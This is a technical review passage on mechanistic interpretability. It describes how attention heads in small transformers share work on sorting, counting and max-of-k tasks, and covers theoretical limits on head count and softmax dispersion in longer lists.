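Models trained to sort lists or count symbols provide more evidence about how heads share work than the few max-of-k models with several heads do. Researchers have seen heads in these models split the vocabulary into ranges, duplicate one another's work, subtract from one another's output and rank the same tokens in opposite orders. Some of these arrangements would work as well for finding a maximum, but heads that each search one range would also need a way to compare ranges.

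### Sorting as repeated selection

Urdshals and Urdshals trained one-layer, attention-only models to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. They took the task from a 2023 puzzle by Callum McDougall, *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*. The model receives the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list so far, and has to output the next number. For the list 8, 3, 5, it should output 3 at the separator, 5 after the 3 and 8 after the 5.

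At the separator, the model must find the minimum, which is max-of-k with the order reversed. At every later step, it needs the smallest number larger than the current one, as in Zhou and colleagues' sorting program. The trained heads give their highest scores to numbers just above the current one and copy what they attend to.

One head is enough for this. In the pair's earlier forum post, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, a one-head model reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 100 training steps. Bagiński and Kolly found the same kind of attention in a 2023 hackathon project, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. They report that the pattern was clearest with one head and that adding heads led to more complex algorithms. They described themselves as beginners, but their observation agrees with the later, more detailed study.

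### How two heads come to split the numbers

Urdshals and Urdshals followed their main two-head model through training.

1. For roughly the first 100 steps, the model's errors fall quickly and both heads start to copy numbers.
2. The heads then copy large ranges that partly overlap, and performance levels off.
3. From about step 1,000, the overlap shrinks until the heads copy separate ranges. Performance improves again, and an estimate of the solution's complexity falls.

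The regions that Urdshals and Urdshals list imply that the heads divide the work into five alternating bands, three for one head and two for the other, rather than into low and high halves. The split appears in the OV circuits before it is clear in the QK circuits. According to the forum post, attention changes only slightly at first, and the attention scores settle into distinct regions much later.

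The bands get narrower when the numbers in a list are closer together. When the lists had 20 numbers instead of ten, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list fell from 4.7 to 2.5, and the heads formed more, narrower bands. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that a head can make its scores change more steeply if each band is narrow. Across their datasets, the steepness of the scores relative to their overall size was nearly inversely proportional to the average gap, which supports this explanation.

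With three or four heads, still only two split the numbers between them. In the three-head model, the other head lowered the logit of whatever it attended to. In the four-head model, one of the others lowered logits and the last gradually came to copy the whole range. Late in training, that last head seemed to do most of the sorting, while the two range-specific heads made small adjustments. This looks similar to the attention in Bau Lab's four-head model for single digits, where one head attends to the maximum on every list and two others do so only on some.

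The evidence for the split is mostly visual. Urdshals and Urdshals identified it from the OV tables, and the ablations they describe are from a different model whose heads don't split the numbers. They trained the main model from only three seeds, and the number of bands varied by at most one. The split also appeared when they removed weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, but it was clear only for numbers below about 20.

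### How the training lists change the arrangement

The same two-head architecture can use its heads in very different ways. Urdshals and Urdshals built training lists in which neighbouring numbers, once sorted, differed by at least 2 and at most a set limit. The table shows the results for datasets with an average gap of 5.0 to 5.2. Where seeds disagreed, it gives the most common result.

| Largest gap allowed | Variance of the gaps | Arrangement at the end of training |
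|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | 4.9 to 6.8 | One head sorts, and the other's circuits are orders of magnitude weaker |
| 12 to 19 | 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies every number, and the other lowers the logits of numbers it attends to |
| 21 to 27 | 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads copy separate ranges |

A model may therefore have two heads but use one for nearly all the work. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that on less varied lists, a second head helps too little to withstand weight decay, but they didn't test different strengths of decay. The average and variance of the gaps don't fully determine how the heads divide the work either. Two other datasets had an average gap of 2.2. Training on the one with a variance of 2.2 produced a head that lowers logits, while training on the one with a variance of 2.3 produced a model in which one head sorts alone. This is the reverse of the order in the table.

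When the model had to sort four random numbers, the gaps averaged 10.7 with a variance of 65, and the heads split the numbers between them. Random lists for max-of-4 also have large, varied gaps, so the same rule would predict a split there. The prediction is weak because the rule comes entirely from sorting, where every gap matters.

### Heads that subtract

A copy-suppressing head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. McDougall and co-authors first described one in the language model GPT-2. In the sorting models, such a head emerged when Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with large gaps until the average gap was 2.2. The weaker head's bands shrank as the other head took them over. Once they could shrink no further, the weaker head began to suppress numbers across the whole range.

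Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average didn't affect accuracy, but it made the model slightly less confident in its answers. In GPT-2, by contrast, McDougall and co-authors found evidence that copy suppression reduces overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals think whether suppression raises or lowers confidence depends on the model's accuracy, since a model that is always right benefits from more confidence.

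Subtraction can increase confidence if the suppressing head attends relatively more to the runner-up. Suppose the copying head puts weights of 0.8 on the right number and 0.2 on the runner-up, and its full attention adds 10 to a number's logit. The right number then leads by 6. If the suppressing head has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and its full attention subtracts 2, it takes 0.8 from the right number and 1.2 from the runner-up. The lead rises to 6.4. This is only one possible explanation, and any difference in the two heads' attention is probably small, because their score tables are similar.

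Copy suppression would work in a max-of-k model too, because it doesn't depend on how the main head selects its number. A universal head could do the selecting while a second head made small corrections. The two heads' attention plots might look much the same, so an analyst would have to check their OV circuits to tell them apart.

### Sorting without selecting

A head can also produce a sorted list without attending mainly to the number it outputs, as Qi and Zhong found in a one-head model during a 2023 bootcamp. Another of their models, trained on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 14, did sort by selecting. It attended to numbers above the current one, especially the smallest of them, and correctly sorted all 3,003 possible sets. That method fails when numbers can repeat, because the next number may equal the current one.

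The model that worked differently sorted up to ten digits with repeats. It could attend to the whole list from every position and had to output the sorted digit for each position directly. In the middle of the list, it attended almost equally to the digits from 0 to 8. Qi and Zhong explain its output with a formula. If $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the digits and *k* is the position in the sorted list, counting from 0, the logit for answer *x* behaves like

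$$f_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(0,\,a_i-x)+\left(k+\tfrac12\right)x$$

When *x* rises by one, the sum falls by the number of digits no larger than *x*, while the other term rises by *k* + ½. The logit therefore keeps rising until more than *k* digits are no larger than *x*, which happens at the digit that belongs in position *k*. The other term comes from attention to a start token, and this attention increases steadily with position.

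The maximum is in position *n* − 1, where the formula simplifies to

$$f_{n-1}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(a_i,x)-\frac{x}{2}$$

For the input 3, 7, 4, 7, the formula gives logits of 16 for the answer 6, 17.5 for 7 and 17 for 8, so the model outputs 7. It doesn't need the impractically large logits of the equal-attention head described earlier, because each number also affects the logits for other answers.

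In this model, the digit 9 usually got less attention than the others. Its term min(0, 9 − *x*) is zero for every possible answer, so the model can output a 9 without attending to it. When finding the minimum, however, the head attended more to smaller digits, the reverse of the mechanism in Gross and colleagues' models. We therefore can't tell from high accuracy alone whether a head selects the maximum through attention.

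Qi and Zhong tested the method on a million harder lists and found two errors. In one, the list had a single 0 and seven 9s, and the model output a 5 after the 0. Another one-head model, which could attend only to earlier positions, sorted 98.6 per cent of random lists with repeats. It spread its attention evenly among the digits from 0 to 4 but showed signs of the "next larger number" pattern from 5 to 9. Qi and Zhong think it mixed the two methods, though they aren't certain. If so, a single head can use different methods for different parts of the range.

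### Redundant heads in counting

The counting models of Zsámboki and colleagues have 16 heads in one layer. Each model reads a string of 0s, 1s and irrelevant 2s. It must output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, and then output an end marker.

Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each head's output to see which heads contained the answer. The classifier reached over 98 per cent accuracy on about half of the heads, but did little better than chance on about 40 per cent. Groups of three or four heads were enough for almost perfect classification. This is good evidence of a redundant ensemble, because many heads independently contained the same information.

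The model's own output layer couldn't use the heads so easily. When Zsámboki and colleagues kept one head at a time and set the others to zero, the model's accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing, for all but one of the heads. It reached perfect accuracy only with all 16 heads.

The difference comes largely from the constant amounts that heads add to the logits. Suppose a head favours the answer 4, by 3 points when there are more 1s and by 1 point when there aren't. It distinguishes the two cases perfectly, but on its own it always answers 4. If the other heads together subtract 2 points, the model gets both cases right. Zsámboki and colleagues attribute these offsets to the end marker, whose logit the model has to balance against those of the two answers. Setting heads to zero also removed their offsets, so the 50 per cent scores don't show that each head depends on the others to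 count.

Redundancy is probably easier in counting than in max-of-k. A successful counting head attends about equally to 0s and 1s and at most a tenth as much to 2s. When Zsámboki and colleagues removed attention to the 2s by hand, all the heads performed almost perfectly as long as neither 0s nor 1s got more than about ten times the weight of the other. Some heads separated the two cases very well early in training, before their scores had stabilised. A max-of-k head has to put 64 numbers in order, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

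Training the heads together didn't seem to help either. In models with a width of 2, 1.7 per cent of heads trained alone allowed perfect classification, compared with 0.2 per cent of heads trained in groups of 64.

### A partition in counting distinct symbols

Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) is a puzzle about a two-layer model, with four heads per layer, that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Each symbol is a letter from a to j. Enouen reports in a blog post, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, that the second-layer heads divide the symbols among themselves.

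| Second-layer head | Symbols it counts | How it detects them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | It attends to b if present, and otherwise to the start token |
| 1 | f | It attends to f if present, and otherwise to d, g or h |
| 2 | a, d, g, h | It reads a record that the first layer builds up at later positions |
| 3 | c, e, i, j | Each symbol present reduces its attention to the start token, which favours low counts |

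The main evidence is the ablation mentioned earlier. Ablating a head reduced accuracy to zero when that head's symbols were present, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they were absent. The predicted count also fell by about the number of distinct symbols the head should have counted, as we would expect if the heads' contributions are added together.

The result depends on which sequences Enouen used to calculate the average output. Any given symbol appears in about 65 per cent of random sequences. An average over all random sequences would therefore include a partial count for each symbol, and should make the model overcount when the head's own symbols are absent. The reported figures make more sense if the average came from sequences without those symbols.

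The partition also applies only to the second layer. Each first-layer head serves two of the groups, for example by passing on information about both a and i, so removing one should cause errors in both. The analysis covers a single model and nobody has formally reviewed it, but other interventions in it support the account. Forcing head 2 to attend to the last position with a complete record kept accuracy at 100 per cent, while forcing it to attend to the first reduced accuracy to 0.2 per cent.

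### Heads with opposite preferences

Two heads can examine all the relevant tokens but select different ones. This happened in an informal experiment on attention superposition, the idea that a model can spread patterns of attention over several heads and so represent more patterns than it has heads. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly study the same idea by defining five artificial heads and training a model with fewer heads to represent them.

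In the informal experiment, a one-layer model with two heads had to identify an unordered pair of tokens, each 1, 2, 3 or 4. The heads learned to rank the tokens in opposite orders.

| Head | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |

Each head attended almost entirely to its most preferred token in the sequence. If the pair was 3 and 4, head 0 attended to the 3 and head 1 to the 4. Head 0 then raised the logits for pairs containing a 3, except "2 and 3", because it would have attended to a 2 if there had been one. Head 1 did the same for pairs containing a 4, except "1 and 4". The pair "3 and 4" was the only answer whose logit both heads raised. The model solved the task perfectly, and most models with large enough value vectors learned this arrangement.

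If the rankings had followed numerical order, one head would have found the maximum and the other the minimum. The experiment therefore supports part of the universal-head hypothesis by showing that training can produce heads that rank tokens and attend to the highest-ranked one present. But it involved only four relevant tokens, and the rankings weren't numerical. The task also required both tokens. In max-of-k, the minimum provides little information about the answer, so a second head with the reverse ranking would be much less useful.

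### Why a maximum is harder to divide

A partition suits counting distinct symbols because the heads' contributions add up. If the sequence contains both b and f, the head for each symbol adds one to the count, and neither head needs information about the other's symbol. In max-of-k, a 30 is irrelevant if the sequence also contains a 51, so the model must stop the head that handles 30 from determining the answer.

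Sorting also requires comparisons, but after the first step the current number shows roughly where the answer will be. If the current number is 10, the next is usually only a little higher. In the main model of Urdshals and Urdshals, only 0.9 per cent of later steps jumped over a whole band. On these steps the model gave the right answer a typical probability of about 54 to 74 per cent, compared with 96 to 98 per cent on the others. A max-of-k model can infer much less about the answer from the last number in its unsorted list.

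The answers are also less evenly spread when finding a maximum than when sorting. A sorting model has to output every number in the list, so each band of values comes up regularly. In random lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, the maximum is 32 or above about 94 per cent of the time, so a head that handled only the lower half would rarely determine the answer. The boundary would have to be around 54 for two heads to each handle about half of the maxima.

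### Building a maximum from two ranges

Range-specific heads can still find a maximum if the heads for higher ranges write larger logits. Suppose a low head handles the numbers from 0 to 31 and a high head those from 32 to 63. Given the list 12, 30, 45, 51, the low head writes a logit for 30 and the high head writes a larger one for 51, so the model outputs 51.

1. The low head scores 30 above 12 and gives the other numbers very low scores, so it attends to the 30. The high head attends to the 51 in the same way.
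2. The low head adds 1 to the logit for 30, and the high head adds 2 to the logit for 51.
3. The logit for 51 is higher, so the model outputs the maximum.

A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so it must attend to something even when a list has no numbers in the head's range. A special token that adds nothing to the logits would be a harmless target. The token's score has to be lower than that of any number in the head's range but higher than that of any number outside it.

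The high head must write enough to win even when its attention is divided. Let *A* be the amount that the low head adds with full attention and *B* the equivalent for the high head. If the high head puts a weight of *W* on the maximum, the model needs

$$B\,W>A$$

Suppose the high head has a slope of 1.236, the average in Gross and colleagues' one-head models. The hardest case in a list of four is one low number with three close high ones, such as 30, 50, 50, 51. The high head then gives the 51 a weight of 0.63, so *B* must be at least 1.6 times *A*. With four ranges, if each head wrote 1.6 times as much as the one below it, the top head would write only about four times as much as the bottom one.

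Both heads could also attend to the maximum of the whole list and divide only the copying. The low head would copy the maximum only if it was below 32, and the high head only if it was 32 or above. They would never promote competing answers, so the high head wouldn't have to write larger logits. The sorting models may have gone through a similar stage, since their OV circuits split before their attention changed much.

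Ablating the high head would distinguish the two constructions, even though both would fail when the maximum was 32 or above.

| On the list 12, 30, 45, 51 | Each head searches its own range | Heads share the search and split the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Low head attends to | 30 | 51 |
| High head attends to | 51 | 51 |
| Answer without the high head | 30, the largest low number | A default answer that doesn't depend on the list |

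## When is one head enough, and why would training use more?

One attention head is enough to find the maximum of a list, as the hand-built head showed, even in a model that has several. The proofs that one head is not enough apply to harder tasks, such as finding the maximum and the minimum at once. But those proofs concern which weights could exist, and training may still find weights that use every available head. A 2026 theory of how heads come to differ suggests that spare heads start out learning the same thing, although it describes a simpler model than any max-of-k transformer.

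### One ranking for two extremes

If a head's query is fixed, each number gets the same raw attention weight (the exponential of its score) in every list. The head therefore ranks the numbers in only one way, and ranking large numbers higher can leave the minimum with almost no attention. With the slope of 1.236 that Gross and colleagues measured, a head puts only about 0.24 per cent of its attention on the 3 in the list 3, 7, 7, 7. In the list 3, 63, 63, 63, the 3 gets a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻³³, which rounding would normally erase. The head's output would then be the same as for four 63s, and no later step could recover the 3.

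The theorem in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* measures this conflict exactly. It covers lists of *n* integers from 1 to *M* and a head with a fixed query and no information about position. Two linear read-outs take the head's output, and one must give the minimum and the other the maximum of every list. The value vectors have *d* components, each a multiple of $2^{-p}$, and a length of at most ℓ. One head can support both read-outs only if

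$$d\,(1+p+\log_2 \ell)\;\geq\;N$$

where *N* is the smaller of (*n* − 1)/2 and 1 + √(*M* − 1), after rounding both down to whole numbers.

There is no limit on the precision of the attention weights or on the size of the read-out weights.

For lists of four, the right-hand side is 1, which every head satisfies. With 64 different numbers, it never exceeds 8, however long the list. For a head with 32-dimensional value vectors of length up to 32 and ten binary places per entry, the left-hand side would be 512. The theorem would then rule the head out only if it had to handle more than 262,144 different numbers in lists longer than 1,026.

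A wide enough head can support both tasks if each of 64 numbers has its own slot in the value vector and the head attends equally to all four items. Its output then holds each number's share of the list. The maximum read-out weights each slot four times as heavily as the slot below it, and the minimum read-out does the reverse. Both are always right, because three copies of one number can't outweigh one copy of the next. But the read-out weights would have to span about 38 orders of magnitude, which makes this as impractical as the equal-attention head described earlier.

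For either extreme alone, the paper constructs a much narrower head, with 34-dimensional value vectors for 64 numbers. Every component is 1 or −1, and any two vectors differ in at least a quarter of their components. Each number's value vector is also its read-out vector, so full attention to a number gives it a logit of 34 and every other number at most 17. For lists of four, the construction uses a slope of 7, far steeper than in the trained models. It shows one way to copy 64 numbers through about 32 dimensions, the step that Gross and colleagues couldn't explain compactly. However, it proves only that such a head can exist and doesn't describe trained weights.

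### Why the two tasks conflict

The proof relies on a theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935.

1. Write down the attention weights of the numbers from 1 to *M* in numerical order. However irregular they are, about √*M* of them must form a sequence that never falls or never rises. For 64 numbers, there is always such a sequence of at least eight.
2. Suppose the sequence never falls. In a list with one copy of a smaller number *x* and *n* − 1 copies of a larger number *z*, each *z* gets at least as much attention as *x*. So *x* contributes at most 1/*n* of the head's output, but the minimum read-out must still answer *x*.
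3. This is possible only if the value vector of *x* stands out. There must be a direction in which it extends more than *n* − 1 times as far as the value vector of any larger number in the sequence.
4. The same holds for every number in the sequence except the largest, so the value vectors are nearly independent of one another. Fully independent vectors would need one dimension each. Fitting them into fewer dimensions takes longer or more finely graded vectors, which is why ℓ and *p* appear in the inequality.

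If the sequence never rises, the same steps apply to the maximum.

The paper does not settle in general whether a neural network in place of the linear read-out could avoid the conflict. An appendix shows that such a network would have to be very sensitive to small changes in the head's output. When one 7 in a list of *n* 7s becomes a 3, the minimum drops from 7 to 3. But if a 7 gets at least as much attention as a 3, the head's output moves by at most 1/*n* of the distance between their value vectors. If a 3 gets more attention, the maximum has the same problem when a single 7 joins a list of 3s. For value vectors a fixed distance apart, the network's sensitivity must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the list. A head that only has to find the maximum can avoid this by giving the 7 far more attention.

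### How the maximum compares with harder tasks

We can see which tasks need a second head by looking at lists of two numbers, each 0 or 1. One head's output for these lists always lies on a line segment, with 0, 0 at one end, 1, 1 at the other, and the two mixed lists in between. A cut near the first end separates the lists whose maximum is 1, and a cut near the other end separates the list whose minimum is 1. But the maximum minus the minimum is 1 only for the mixed lists, and no single cut can separate the middle of a segment from both ends. A linear read-out can therefore get both the maximum and the minimum from one head here, but not their difference, however wide the head is. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* credits the geometric argument to Viswanathan.

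The paper extends it to longer lists of bits and to read-outs that take the sign of a polynomial. The number of heads multiplied by the degree of the read-out polynomial must be at least the task's threshold degree, which is the lowest degree of any polynomial in the bits themselves whose sign gives the right answer. For the maximum, the sum of the bits minus a half has the right sign, so the threshold degree is 1, and one head with a linear read-out is enough. Parity, which is deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, has a threshold degree equal to the length of the list.

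*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) covers one-layer, attention-only models with a linear read-out. It proves that *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1, even with position information and unlimited width and precision. Almost all functions of *n* bits need far more heads, at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/*n*². The maximum of a list of bits is among the functions that need the fewest.

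Their proof generalises the contradiction that ruled out a single head for two-digit numbers. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns the model's decision into the sign of a sum whose terms each depend on at most one bit per head. With *k* heads and *k* + 1 bits, every term leaves out at least one bit. So if we add up the sums for all the lists with an even number of 1s and subtract the sums for the others, every term cancels. If the model were always right, the result couldn't be zero. The two-digit example is the case with one head and two yes-or-no choices, the order of the tens digits and the order of the ones digits.

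### Several maxima at once

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, studied outputs that are quantities and depend on several extremes. Their targets have the form

$$H(x_1,\dots,x_T)=F_0\Big(\min_{t\in S_1} f_1(x_t),\ \dots,\ \min_{t\in S_D} f_D(x_t)\Big)$$

where each set *S* contains at least a quarter of the *T* positions. A maximum fits this form as the minimum of a decreasing function. Unlike the models in the previous theorems, theirs has a neural network after the attention layer.

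With *D* heads, each only two dimensions wide, the number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows as a power of 1/ε that doesn't depend on the length of the list. With only *s* heads, where *s* is less than *D*, it grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{k}$, where *n* is the width of each head and

$$k=\frac{T/4-s-D+1}{(n+1)s+1}-1$$

This lower bound requires each function *f* to reach its lowest value at exactly one point and curve upwards there in every direction. These points must all differ, and the result must respond to a change in any of the *D* minima. The bound also requires embeddings of length at most 1, weights no larger than 1 in size, and a two-layer network after the attention layer. Yu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the maximum plus the minimum of numbers between 0 and 1. That sum doesn't quite meet the conditions, because the functions involved are straight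 lines, but the similar function (min *x*)² + (1 − max *x*)² does.

For that target, with a list of length 128 and one head of width 2, *k* is 6.5. Once the permitted error is small, halving it would multiply the lower bound on the number of parameters by about 90. With one head of width 32, *k* is negative, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound. If the head has room to store the whole list, the network can find the extremes without selective attention. A single maximum has *D* = 1, so the lower bound never applies to it.

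Yu and colleagues also trained one-layer models to output the sum of four maxima, each taken along a different direction over a set of random four-dimensional vectors. In one version, they kept the total width at about 32 and divided it among one to five heads. The table gives the models' unexplained variance in parts per million.

| Heads | Lists of 8 | Lists of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,500 | 30,300 |
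| 2 | 7,170 | 10,200 |
| 3 | 211 | 477 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The error drops sharply at four heads, and extra width can't explain the drop because the total width hardly changes. A fifth head makes little further difference, and the results don't show what it does. This is good evidence that a model needs four heads to compute four maxima accurately, although one head already accounts for about 97 per cent of the variance.

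Their experiment on real text is harder to interpret. Two-layer models were given 64 passages and had to pick the one that answered a query. Training accuracy rose from 15 per cent with one head to 99 per cent with 12, but accuracy on new queries fell from 13 to 9 per cent. The total width grew with the number of heads, so the larger models may have memorised more of the training set.

### How heads come to differ during training

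In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed how gradient descent trains several heads. In their task, every token is a long vector of *D* random numbers. They add a signal to one token at a random position, and the model must output that token. The signal combines a few fixed directions, in amounts that can vary between sequences.

Each head has one trainable vector and scores a token by its dot product with that vector. The model averages what the heads retrieve and has no value or output matrices to train, so a head can only learn where to attend. Training uses fresh random sequences at every step and no weight decay. When *D* is very large, a few equations for each head's alignment with the signal directions describe the whole course of training.

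At first, all the heads learn the same thing. In a simulation with two heads and *D* = 10,000, one component of the signal was constant and another randomly flipped between positive and negative. Both heads began to align with the constant component at about time 1, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. They showed no alignment with the flipping component until about time 10, when one head began to favour its positive version and the other its negative version. Each head is useful on the half of the sequences that have the sign it favours.

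The delay arises because identical heads receive identical updates and so stay identical. Only small random differences, from initialisation or the choice of training sequences, can separate them, and these take time to grow. Sagitova and colleagues prove that the delay is proportional to the logarithm of *D* if the initial weights and the constant component are small. Their simulations show the same two phases when these are larger.

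When several components vary, the heads learn them one after another, starting with the one that varies most. A heuristic argument and numerical solutions of the equations support this account of the later stages, but there is no full proof. With ordinary softmax, a head usually learns a mixture of components. In one example with two varying components, four heads each learned a different combination of positive and negative signs. A head that starts on a side with too many heads can switch sides later, which makes the final division more even.

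### Redundant heads and the Bayes-softmax

Averaging the heads adds noise because each head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that doesn't match the current signal still contributes mostly noise. A head that gives high scores to the positive version of a signal is worse than uninformative when the sign flips, because it then gives the informative token an unusually low score. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax can't get arbitrarily close to zero error in this model if signals occur with both signs. Learning a fixed multiplier for each head doesn't solve the problem, because different heads are unhelpful in different sequences.

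Their alternative, the Bayes-softmax, normalises all the heads together. If head *h* gives token *i* a score of $s_{hi}$ and has a learned bias of $b_h$, the combined weight on the token is

$$w_i=\frac{\sum_h \exp(s_{hi}+b_h)}{\sum_j\sum_h \exp(s_{hj}+b_h)}$$

For example, suppose one head scores two tokens 5 and 0, and a second head scores both 0. Averaging the heads' ordinary softmaxes gives the first token a weight of 0.75, because the second head divides its attention equally. The Bayes-softmax with zero biases gives it 0.99, because the second head's low scores hardly affect the total.

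In this task, the Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest possible error with one head per possible signal. In simulations, trained models reached this error, and adding more heads did not lower it further. Heads with the Bayes-softmax also tended to learn separate components. When Sagitova and colleagues used images of handwritten digits as signals, ten heads with ordinary softmax learned blends of digits, while ten with the Bayes-softmax learned clearly distinct digits. How neatly heads specialise can therefore depend on which softmax the model uses.

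Redundant heads can do less harm in other models. Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant components are harmless in the limit in earlier work on models that learn linear regression from examples in their input. In a max-of-k transformer, a spare head can have a weak OV circuit or attend to a token that adds nothing to the logits.

### What this implies for max-of-k

In this theory, heads specialise because the feature that marks the right token varies. In max-of-k that feature is always the same, because the largest number is the right one in every list. The nearest equivalent in the theory is a constant signal, for which all the heads align with the same direction and have no varying component to divide among them. If the comparison holds, the simplest prediction for max-of-k is several similar, redundant heads rather than heads that divide the task.

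That prediction is tentative because the theory doesn't include OV circuits, where the split between ranges first appeared in the sorting models of Urdshals and Urdshals. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a partition.

A spare head might stay in use because the loss doesn't depend on how heads share the work. Suppose two heads attend identically, and with full attention they raise the right logit by *a* and *b*. The model's answer depends only on *a* + *b*, so the training loss is the same whether the strengths are 10 and 10 or 20 and 0. Each strength is a product of weights in the *V* and *O* matrices. If those two factors start out equal, gradient descent increases each strength in proportion to its current size. Heads that start at 0.1 and 0.3 would then reach 5 and 15, so the stronger head wouldn't tend to take over completely. We therefore can't infer that a model with spare heads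 will use only one, even though one is enough.

### Which training choices could matter

A model with more heads can divide the work in more ways, but it doesn't necessarily spread it across all of them. In the sorting models, only two heads split the numbers between them, even when the model had three or four. The single-digit max-of-k evidence comes from one four-head model, so it can't show how the division of work changes with the number of heads.

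Narrow heads should make sharing more likely, because a head's width limits the rank of its OV table. Two narrow heads could together copy 64 numbers more evenly than one could. This argument is based only on the architecture. Yu and colleagues varied head width in their fixed-width experiment, but they used a task that needed four heads.

Weight decay probably favours fewer heads because each active head needs its own QK circuit to rank the numbers, and one such circuit adds a smaller penalty than two. The penalty on the *V* and *O* weights doesn't depend on how the two heads in the example share the total strength. When the factors are balanced, the squared weights add up to twice that total, which is 40 for strengths of 5 and 15 and for strengths of 0 and 20. The evidence is indirect, since the sorting models still split the numbers without weight decay, though less clearly.

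Initialisation has the best support of the four, at least in the theory. Sagitova and colleagues found that the final division of heads depends on the starting weights. They also conjecture, with support from simulations, that the wait before specialisation is proportional to

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}\right)$$

where η is the scale of the initial weights. For *D* = 10,000, reducing η from 1 to 0.01 would double the wait, so a short training run could end before the heads had separated. The sorting experiments give a mixed picture, since different seeds led to the same arrangement on some datasets but not on others.

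## Does the mechanism survive longer lists?

A head that reliably finds the largest of four numbers can fail on a longer list. Softmax gives every item some weight, so the largest number's share shrinks as the list grows. The models of Gross and colleagues can't be used to test this, because each accepts lists of only one length. In experiments on a related task, one-head models that accept lists of any length became steadily less accurate as the lists grew beyond the training length, and the best remedies only slowed the decline.

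### A head trained on up to 16 items

Veličković and colleagues (2024) call the task max retrieval. Each item has a random value between 0 and 1 and a random label from ten classes, and the model has to output the label of the item with the highest value. If the items are (0.31, class 4), (0.92, class 7) and (0.88, class 2), the right answer is class 7.

A small two-layer network processes each item separately, a single attention head combines the results, and a second two-layer network predicts the class. This tests the mechanism less strictly than an attention-only model would, because the first network can change the values before the head scores them. The model has no position information, and its query is a random number unrelated to the list. Training ran for 100,000 steps on lists of 5 to 16 items.

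The head attended sharply to the item with the highest value on lists of the training sizes, but its attention weights gradually flattened on longer lists with the same distribution of values. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) repeated the experiment in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, using a similar one-head model and 100 random seeds instead of ten.

| Items in the list | Accuracy, Veličković and colleagues (per cent) | Accuracy, Li and colleagues (per cent) |
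|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| 64 | 94.3 | 98.4 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 93.7 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 78.0 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 44.2 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 20.8 |

At 16,384 items, the first set of models did little better than guessing, which would give 10 per cent. At 4,096 items, one set was almost twice as accurate as the other, although both have one head and were trained on lists of at most 16 items. Implementation details can evidently matter as much as some of the remedies below.

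### Why the weights must spread

Dispersion is the spreading of softmax weight over many items as the list grows while the range of scores stays fixed. Veličković and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. Suppose every score lies between *m* and *M*, and let δ be the difference. The numerator of the softmax fraction is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and each of the *n* terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/\theta}$, so

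$$w_i\;\leq\;\frac{e^{M/\theta}}{n\,e^{m/\theta}}\;=\;\frac{e^{\delta/\theta}}{n}$$

With a temperature of 1 and a span of 10, the numerator is about 22,000, so no item in a list of 220,000 can get a weight above about 0.1, whatever the scores within that span. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of $e^{-\delta/\theta}/n$, so every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

The theorem extends this to every head in a transformer, at any depth. It assumes that the inputs come from a finite vocabulary, the layers are continuous functions with fixed parameters, each head attends to the whole list, and the temperature is fixed above zero. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a bounded region. Continuous layers map one closed and bounded region to another, and attention only takes weighted averages, which lie within the region that contains the values. The queries, keys and scores at every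 layer therefore stay bounded however long the list is.

The bound can be extremely loose. In the models of Gross and colleagues, the scores rise by 1.236 per step over 63 steps, a span of about 78. With that span, the bound falls below 1 only when the list has more than about 7 × 10³³ items. Yet the idealised version of the same head fails on a list of five, because four 7s together receive more attention than one 8. The span of the scores determines when dispersion must occur, but a particular list can fail much sooner if the scores of its largest numbers are close together.

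### When low weights are harmless

The theorem limits the weight on each item, but when a model outputs a token, its output depends on the total weight on each number. When lists are drawn at random from a small vocabulary, longer lists contain more copies of the maximum as well as of the other numbers.

A list of 64,000 random numbers from 0 to 63 contains about 1,000 copies of 63. The idealised copying head with a slope of 1.236 gives each copy a weight of only 0.0007, but together they get 0.71, while the 62s together get 0.21, so the head outputs 63. The total of 0.71 hardly changes if the random list is ten times longer. If the list instead contains a single 63 and 63,999 copies of 62, the 63 gets a weight of about 0.00005 and the head outputs 62.

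Between these extremes, errors on random lists become more common as the list grows, then rarer. The table gives approximate error rates for the idealised head.

| Length of a random list | Lists the head gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 per cent |
| 64 | 1 per cent |
| 200 | 6 per cent |
| 500 | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |

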